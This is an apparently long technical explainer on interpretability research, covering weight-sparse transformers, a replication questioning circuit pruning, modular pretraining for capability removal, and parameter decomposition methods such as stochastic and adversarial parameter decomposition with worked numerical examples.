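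If other circuits do use these parts, reuse is a plausible explanation. Across the whole pretraining data, one channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Any circuit whose behaviour depends on being inside a string could use it. However, Gao and colleagues chose this channel as a good example and say that not all nodes are so consistent.

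The other two circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand have more connections to the rest of the network. The circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string uses seven attention channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit that determines whether to output one or two closing brackets has six channels with 283 such edges, and parts that the researchers left out of its description have another 1,217. They expect that either circuit would be hard to trace without task-specific prompts.

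The bracket circuit has a different kind of strong support, because it correctly predicts errors of the full model. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one, and a very long list should dilute the signal until the model mistakes a nested list for a flat one. Both errors occurred in the sparse model, and the second also occurred in dense models of similar ability.

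### What sparsity costs

Removing more weights from a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller but its text predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

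Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors multiply matrices in solid blocks, and when the nonzero weights are scattered, most of each block is zeros. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense models.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense model's predictions, even when a run started in one model and continued in the other.

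In one test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string. Gao and colleagues set the sparse model's quote type channel to its value for a single quote, translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing quote rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. These results show that the bridge can carry a chosen signal into the dense model, but not that the dense model computes that signal the way the sparse model does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents extracting sparse circuits from dense models as a goal for future work.

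### Small circuits that work differently from the model

A replication in 2026 raised doubts about the pruning. It tested sparse and dense models, trained on simple English stories, on three tasks. In the first, the model predicts "he" or "she" to match a name. The second is a simplified form of IOI, in which a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". In the third, the model predicts whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

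The replication mostly reproduced the main result. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, with size this time measured in nodes. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the replication then presented four lines of evidence that they can misrepresent the model.

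In a nonsense version of the pronoun task, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The full model would not be expected to do this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Although the real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, the nonsense result shows that a small, accurate circuit is weak evidence that the model contains the mechanism. Earlier work on image classifiers had also found masks that performed well even when the model's weights were random.

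Second, a pronoun circuit lacked an important attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends to every token equally. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. The three-edge IOI circuit in GPT-2 small probably works in a similar way.

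Third, some nodes play different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One node in an IOI circuit has a negative activation on female names when the circuit runs alone, but a positive activation on male names in the full model. A node in a question circuit separates questions from other sentences only after pruning. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question, so it can't be helping to choose the question mark. Labelling these nodes by their behaviour in the circuit would misdescribe the full model.

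The fourth line of evidence concerns generalisation. In the IOI prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore match the pronoun to the first name, as the task intends, or choose the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. These strategies give different answers when both people have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't be relying on the second strategy.

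The author ran the pruning 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they solved the training prompts but contradicted the model's behaviour elsewhere. Runs that differed only in their random seed also produced circuits with opposite behaviour on new prompts, which is a more serious instability than choosing different but interchangeable edges.

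### The effect of layer normalisation

Layer normalisation is one possible explanation for such small circuits. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number that reflects the stream's overall size. Suppose 50 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5, and the model divides by 10, which leaves a signal of 0.5. Pruning 90% of these nodes leaves five, which write a total of 0.5. If pruning also reduces the size of the stream to 1, the model divides by 1 and the signal is still 0.5.

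Recording the divisors from the full model and using them in the circuit prevented this. In the example, the five nodes would then yield a signal of only 0.05. With these frozen divisors, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the wider of two models but worse in the narrower one. Freezing therefore removes one way of reaching a low loss with too few nodes, but it does not make the circuits reliably faithful. The pruning settings were tuned only once per model and task, so all 100 runs may share the same lucky or unlucky settings, which weakens the comparison.

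### What the replication leaves open

The author concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. The next steps would be to find a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning to satisfy it, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One proposed remedy is to ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded nodes instead of all of them.

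The replication also differed from the original in using zero ablation, chosen because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. Its author later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The four failures therefore show how this kind of pruning can fail, but not how often it did in Gao and colleagues' circuits.

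Their claim that circuits are 16 times smaller is the most open to doubt, because it depends on the automatic search for the smallest circuit that performs well. Their descriptions of the three circuits they interpreted by hand are better supported, because they spent about a day on each circuit and checked the descriptions by intervening on the nodes. The attacks on bracket counting also succeeded on the unpruned model, and they probably would have failed if pruning had created the mechanism they were based on.

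### Single weights over all inputs

If sparse training reduces sharing, a single weight should have a simple role across all text, not just on one task's prompts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this for weights in MLP blocks in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero and found the tokens at which the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs as candidate descriptions of these tokens, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

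To score a description $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies, and then everywhere except where it does not. Let $L_0$ be the normal loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ the losses in the two tests. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0},$$

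and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the description applies leaves a rise of 1, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only in the other places leaves a rise of 8, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the required 0.75. A description must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, since "always" would otherwise get a perfect score.

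The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed when tested on text the description was not based on. In the last column, passing required a reliably high average over ten separate samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Its dense counterpart (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
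| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and data. Even there, a weight in the dense model usually has a smaller effect, so any role it has is harder to detect. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed.

Some weights scored poorly only when their descriptions were too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing quote too early. Its best description scored −0.98 when descriptions could mention only the current token, because it is impossible to tell from a quote mark alone whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when descriptions could also mention the eight preceding tokens.

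A neuron's weights can also show functions that are missing from its label. One neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. So even in a sparse model, a neuron can combine several more specific functions.

The test shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes or how many circuits use it. A weight that matters only after *import* could still be used in every task that involves imports. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable short description, either because they have several roles or because their one role is too complex for the descriptions allowed.

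### Making a trained model sparser

Instead of training a model from scratch, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tune an existing one so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens. They add a gate to every link between two tokens in a head and penalise open gates, but only as long as the model's prediction loss stays near a target. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. Their losses rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo-7B.

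On a copying task, nine heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. Draye and colleagues ranked parts by their individual effects instead of training a mask, which leaves less room for the search to assemble a new mechanism. But they tried both zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave smaller circuits. The circuits are also those of the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning may have changed both its attention and how it does the task.

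*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates a trained weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs, writes to a few outputs, and can be ablated separately. On tasks including IOI, when the sparse factors and transcoders matched the original model equally well, circuits of these units needed fewer edges than circuits of transcoder features to be equally sufficient or necessary. The method used less than 1% as much data as the transcoders. In GPT-2 small, it could replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once after some fine-tuning of the nonzero values.

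### Separating functions by their data

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) cites earlier work that trained models to form clusters with few connections between them. The circuits got smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised for particular tasks.

Roland and colleagues instead use labels on the training data to decide where the model stores a capability. For each subject they may want to remove, such as virology, they add a small module to every MLP block. Every batch of virology text updates the virology modules, but in their experiments on real subjects, only about half of these batches also updated the rest of the model. Deleting the modules after training should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

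In a test on children's stories, the model with a topic's module in place did about as well on that topic as a standard model after 95% of its training. When one topic's module was switched off, the figure for that topic was 61%, which is still high, probably because general language ability helps with any story. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method came close to training a separate model without the unwanted data. But reuse may still be a problem at the level of whole subjects. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with a wanted one.

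*EMO* (2026) trains a model without labels. Each of the model's layers contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and all tokens in a document must use the same pool of experts. Small groups of experts come to specialise in subject areas and remain effective when most of the others are removed.

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on specificity. It divides an ordinary transformer's weights into groups, such as the channels of one head, and uses the gradients during training to assign each group to a shared module or to one of several specialised modules. If the gradients from different subjects point in the same direction, the group goes mainly to the shared module. If one subject's gradients dominate and point in a different direction from the others, the group goes mainly to that subject's module.

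Meng and colleagues then removed each specialised module and compared the damage to its own subject with the average damage to the others. This comparison is similar to the specificity gap for circuits. In Qwen3-32B, the loss rose by 0.166 on the module's own subject and by 0.006 on the others. With random assignments, the increases were 0.030 and 0.010. These modules cover broad subjects such as law or computer code, so the result does not show that circuits for individual behaviours within a subject are separate.

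In a smaller model trained on six artificial tasks, Meng and colleagues also left out the shared module. The model became less accurate, and the specialised modules became less specific on all six tasks. For the copying module, the difference between the damage to its own task and the damage to the others fell from 0.198 to 0.148. Without the shared module, the specialised modules probably had to take on some of the common operations.

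## Splitting the weights into separately removable parts

Training for sparsity produces a different model, so it doesn't help separate circuits in an existing one. Parameter decomposition works on the existing model, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices. A circuit then consists of some of these matrices, so when two circuits share a head, each circuit can include only the parts of the head's weights that it uses.

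### A matrix that two tasks share

Take a layer that multiplies a two-dimensional input by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ -1 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose task A always supplies the input (1, 1) and task B always supplies (1, −1). The layer outputs (4, 2) for A and (2, −4) for B. Both outputs depend on all four weights, so setting any one of them to zero harms both tasks. But we can also write the matrix as

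$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -2 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part turns A's input into (4, 2) and B's into (0, 0). The second turns A's input into (0, 0) and B's into (2, −4). Deleting the second part therefore destroys task B and leaves task A unchanged.

Each part has rank one, so it measures its input along one direction $V$ and writes the result along one direction $U$. The first part is $UV^\top$ with $V = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $U = (4, 2)$. The sum alone does not determine these two parts, because splitting $W$ into its two columns also gives two rank-one matrices that add up to $W$. With that split, however, both tasks would need both matrices.

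If both tasks supplied (1, 1) and used the whole output, they would both need the first part, so the method leaves reused operations shared.

### Three versions of the method

The current version of the method makes four demands of the parts:

1. They add up to the model's weights.
2. Each input needs as few of them as possible.
3. Any set of parts that includes the needed ones is enough to reproduce the model's output on that input.
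4. Each part is as simple as possible.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Each part was a complete set of weights for the network, so a hundred parts took up a hundred times as much memory as the network itself. The method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered for an input, which introduced errors, and the researcher had to choose in advance how many parts to keep.

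In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size parts with rank-one matrices and the gradients with a learned importance function. This is a second neural network that looks at the model's activations and gives every part $c$ a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the input needs the part, and 0 means that one can weaken or remove it freely. The training then runs the model with the weights

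$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where each $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A needed part always keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one can have any strength from zero to full. The training adjusts both the parts and the importance function so that the output stays close to the original model's, and it penalises high values of $g_c$. This version recovered the known mechanisms of several small artificial networks, including some that had defeated the first version in practice.

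Bushnaq and colleagues published the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in May 2026. They used it to split the four-layer language model whose head 1 serves two functions. VPD's loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under the most harmful $r_c$ that an optimiser can find | Any set with the needed parts is enough |
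| Random reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random $r_c$ | Any set with the needed parts is enough |
| Importance | The sum of $\lvert g_c\rvert^p$ | Few parts per input |
| Frequency | Parts that many tokens need | Simple parts |
| Remainder | The difference between $W$ and the sum of its parts | Parts add up to the weights |

Whatever remains of $W$ after subtracting the parts counts as one more part, which no input is allowed to need.

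The frequency term is needed because a rank-one matrix can still hold two functions. If one function reads direction $V_1$, another reads $V_2$, and both write along $U$, their sum is $U(V_1+V_2)^\top$, which also has rank one. When the two functions are active on different tokens, splitting them does not reduce the importance penalty. The frequency term multiplies the number of tokens $s$ that need a part by $\log_2(1+s)$. The resulting penalty is about 666 for one part that 100 tokens need, but about 567 in total for two parts that 50 tokens each need, so training favours the split.

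### Why removing everything at once is too lenient

The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once, so the effects of the removed parts can cancel. Suppose the right answer leads by 2, where one part contributes 2, a second adds 3 and a third subtracts 3. Removing the second and third together leaves the lead at 2, so a circuit with only the first part appears to match the full model exactly. But if we remove only the second, the lead falls to −1 and the model gives the wrong answer. Under the third demand, the circuit for this input must therefore include all three parts.

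Random ablation catches some of these cases, but it is weak when there are many small effects. For example, if half of 100 supposedly unneeded parts each add 0.1 to the lead and the other half each subtract 0.1, removing all of them leaves the lead unchanged. Giving each part a random strength typically changes the lead by about 0.3. An adversary that removes every part with a positive effect and keeps the rest lowers the lead by 5.

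The example also shows how an adversary can be too strict. In superposition, inactive circuits leave many small disturbances that normally cancel, but an adversary could line them up in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to reject a decomposition because of such an attack. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch, so it gains little from noise specific to one text. They have not settled how much robustness a good decomposition should have.

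The third demand also rules out a trivial kind of explanation, in which every training prompt has its own part that only produces the model's answer to that prompt. With all other parts off, every prompt would get the model's answer, even though the parts would have nothing to do with how the model works. This kind of explanation fails once the parts for other prompts are allowed to stay on.

For the same reason, if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the circuits for two prompts, meaning the sets of parts needed for each, their union should give the right output for both. Ordinary circuits don't guarantee this. For example, Mondorf and colleagues' reversing circuit became much worse at reversing when they added the swapping circuit to it.

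### A language model in ten thousand parts

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices and left the embeddings whole. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use. Processing a token requires an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%.

The original model's prediction loss is 2.71. With all the parts at full strength and the remainder left out, the loss is 2.72, and with random ablation of the unneeded parts it is 2.84. When only the needed parts stay on, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for counting a part as needed. The original model had reached a loss that high after about a tenth of its training, so the parts the method leaves out matter to some extent.

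The decomposition does worse on the adversarial test. The KL divergence from the model's predictions was 0.83 after the adversary had optimised for 20 steps, and it rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore changes the output drastically, so the decomposition meets the third demand only against a weak adversary.

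VPD's decomposition of the MLP blocks damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did for the same number of active units. But ordinary transcoders are trained to imitate each block's output, while VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on matched goals, VPD no longer had a clear advantage. It was still less sensitive than transcoders to a mismatch between training and testing.

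The second difference, which bears more directly on sharing, is that a transcoder with more room tends to replace one general feature with several narrow ones. Two tasks may then appear to use different features when the model performs the same operation for both. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders a larger dictionary, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to its size. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether it had half or four times the usual capacity, excluding parts that fire less than once in a million tokens. The third demand explains why VPD's count stayed nearly constant. If the training split one operation into a version for names and a version for numbers, both would respond to the same signal, and leaving the wrong one on would distort the output.

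### Dividing an attention head

The decomposition also divides attention. Leaving out the rotation by which this model encodes distance, the attention score that position $i$ gives position $j$ in head $h$ is

$$\sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c}\cdot x_i)\,(U^h_{Q,c}\cdot U^h_{K,c'})\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_j).$$

Each term belongs to one part $c$ of the query matrix and one part $c'$ of the key matrix. The first factor measures how strongly the query part responds to the current token, and the last factor measures how strongly the key part responds to the earlier token. Only the middle factor, which measures how well the two parts match, differs between heads. A head can therefore combine several pairs of parts, each of which may also act in other heads.

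The pairs behind attention to recent tokens and to punctuation involve parts that are active almost everywhere, but a third function is more selective. One query part in layer 1 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but it usually matters only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", and rarely after "she" or "they". This selectivity comes from two key parts, one that responds to "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there" and also to "here" and "it". Both match the query part mainly in head 3 and, less strongly, in head 5.

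The resulting detector is crude, since it also attends to an "it" in an earlier sentence that has nothing to do with the verb. The separation is also incomplete, because although the scores are a sum, the softmax then normalizes them to a fixed total of attention, so removing one pair changes how much attention the others direct.

### Six nodes or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues next built attribution graphs whose nodes are parts at particular token positions. Each edge is a gradient-based estimate of one part's direct influence on another, so it holds only for the prompt being analyzed. Choosing the nodes also let them compare ablation schemes directly.

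The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and retrained only their importance values to find the fewest nodes that preserve this one prediction. The search left 150 nodes when it included an adversary, but only six when it just switched off the parts rated unimportant. The table shows the probability of "her" for each graph under three treatments of the other parts.

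| Parts outside the graph | 150 nodes | 6 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial strengths | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six nodes have a simple interpretation. Four use attention in layer 3 to carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two detect the verb and promote a pronoun. Together, the six nodes also predict "her" after "The lady lost". A search with random ablation found a set of 14 nodes, which failed under attack as completely as the set of six.

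Removing the small graph's layer 3 attention output part from the full model changes the top prediction to "his", so the graph is at least partly right. But it gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that it leaves out the routes to other answers. The large graph has the same fault when every part outside it is turned off, and it also loses probability under attack.

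The problem with the lenient test is clearer on a second prompt. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing layer 1's attention output parts at the last position lowers this to 0.015, so the full model depends on them. In the lenient test, with everything outside a graph of 158 nodes turned off, removing the same parts left the probability at almost exactly 1. Under adversarial ablation, it fell to 0.021. The adversarial result matches the full model here, whereas the lenient test would wrongly lead us to conclude that layer 1 attention is irrelevant.

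Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the work that finds circuits by masking. Their evidence comes from a few individual prompts in one small model, but it fits the earlier cases of pruned circuits that work differently from the full model.

The graphs also show what prompts share in more detail than a list of heads could. For "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", the search with an adversary kept 160 nodes, 95 of which are also in the princess graph, an overlap of 0.44 for prompts that differ in one word. The shared nodes include those that detect the verb and promote a pronoun, but not those that carry the femaleness of "princess". The male version may be a default, since the model predicted "his" when Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six nodes of the small prince graph.

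### Rewriting one part by hand

If a part is separate, one should be able to change what it does without disturbing the rest of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with one of six parts in the output matrix of the third MLP block. These six parts respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. The researchers kept the direction the chosen part reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the logit of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

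For comparison, they trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, to have the same effect while changing as little else as possible. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, but it relied on the decomposition, which used the model's training data.

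This was an easy test of isolation. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, and they measured side effects on the wider dataset only at tokens that do not need the edited part. The result shows that the edit has little effect where the part is not needed. We learn less from it about a part that several tasks need, where an edit for one task would also change the others.

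### Decomposing only what a task uses

Most of the effort in a full decomposition goes into behaviour outside the scope of a given study. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) recover only the parts needed to process chosen inputs. They leave the rest of each matrix as a single catch-all part, equal to the original matrix minus the recovered parts.

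Training alternates between the chosen inputs and ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, an adversary may weaken or remove the catch-all, so the recovered parts must be able to perform the computation without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all is always fully on, and training penalizes any need for the recovered parts.

The two-by-two matrix shows why the ordinary text is necessary. If we trained only on task A's input (1, 1), the method might return

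$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives the correct output (4, 2). But this part also responds to task B's input, and removing it from $W$ would change B's output from (2, −4) to (−2, −6). Including B's input in the training, with a penalty for using the part there, pushes the method towards the part that ignores B.

In the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey first targeted two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". They found 77 parts and compared them with those from separate decompositions for each prompt. Of the 69 that had a close match, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas one and 32 both. A test of specificity needs this division into a shared core and two exclusive sets.

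They then tested such exclusive parts in a twelve-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. Removing the parts specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and barely changed predictions on other text (divergence below 0.01). Removing parts from a decomposition trained on only the two prompts always had large side effects.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions of a numpy part and a pandas part in each of two matrices, one attention and one MLP. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most other predictions hardly changed. The training had not optimised for this, and they tried only these two pairs, so the result is good evidence that the parts correspond to something real in the model, although short memorised phrases are among the easiest things to isolate.

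CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, was a broader target. Vigouroux and Sharkey recovered 1,638 parts from the four-layer model, using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made only of these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by 2 or more on every other language they tried.

The 1,638 parts are sufficient for CSS, but many of them are also used on other text. To damage predictions on CSS alone, Vigouroux and Sharkey had to select parts that fire often on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One of these is active on CSS indentation but not Python indentation. Removing the selected parts worsened predictions on CSS and barely changed them on the other languages.

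### What the method cannot yet separate

The parts are not unique. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the full decomposition from different random starting points, the best-matching parts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of this variation is harmless. If every input needs both parts of a two-by-two matrix, many different pairs of parts add up to the same matrix, and only their sum has a meaning. The researcher then has to group parts into larger units. The method that Bushnaq and colleagues propose groups parts that the same token needs, so it can fail to group a query part and a key part that work together from different positions.

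The parts also depend on the choice of target data. The two import prompts needed 77 parts in the targeted decomposition, but the same prompts activate 1,708 parts in the full decomposition. Parts that always occur together in the target data can merge into one, even if they serve separate functions elsewhere.

Like other searches for a small circuit, the method can also keep one of two redundant mechanisms and treat the other as unneeded. Even a perfect adversary would not expose this omission. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small model to copy a number through either of two attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. They found signs of the same omission for CSS, but not for the import prompts. A researcher who wants to erase a capability could therefore leave a working copy in the catch-all.

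The compute required has so far limited the method to small models. Judging by its published dimensions, the importance network for the 67-million-parameter model has about 540 million parameters, and each training step includes several rounds of optimisation by the adversary. Targeted decomposition needs less compute, but the largest model it has been tested on so far is the twelve-layer model.

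Functions that are always active may be the hardest to divide. In a discussion of VPD's announcement, a reader objected that the method relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, whereas the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be active much of the time. One of the developers replied that frequent use is not a problem in itself, since VPD found the previous-token parts, which nearly every token needs. But if many circuits in the same layer were active on every token, they would be hard to separate. In theory, VPD should be able to separate two very frequent circuits unless they are always active together, but the developer did not know whether it could in practice. Common support probably poses this problem, because the training data contain few examples in which one piece of it is active and another is not.
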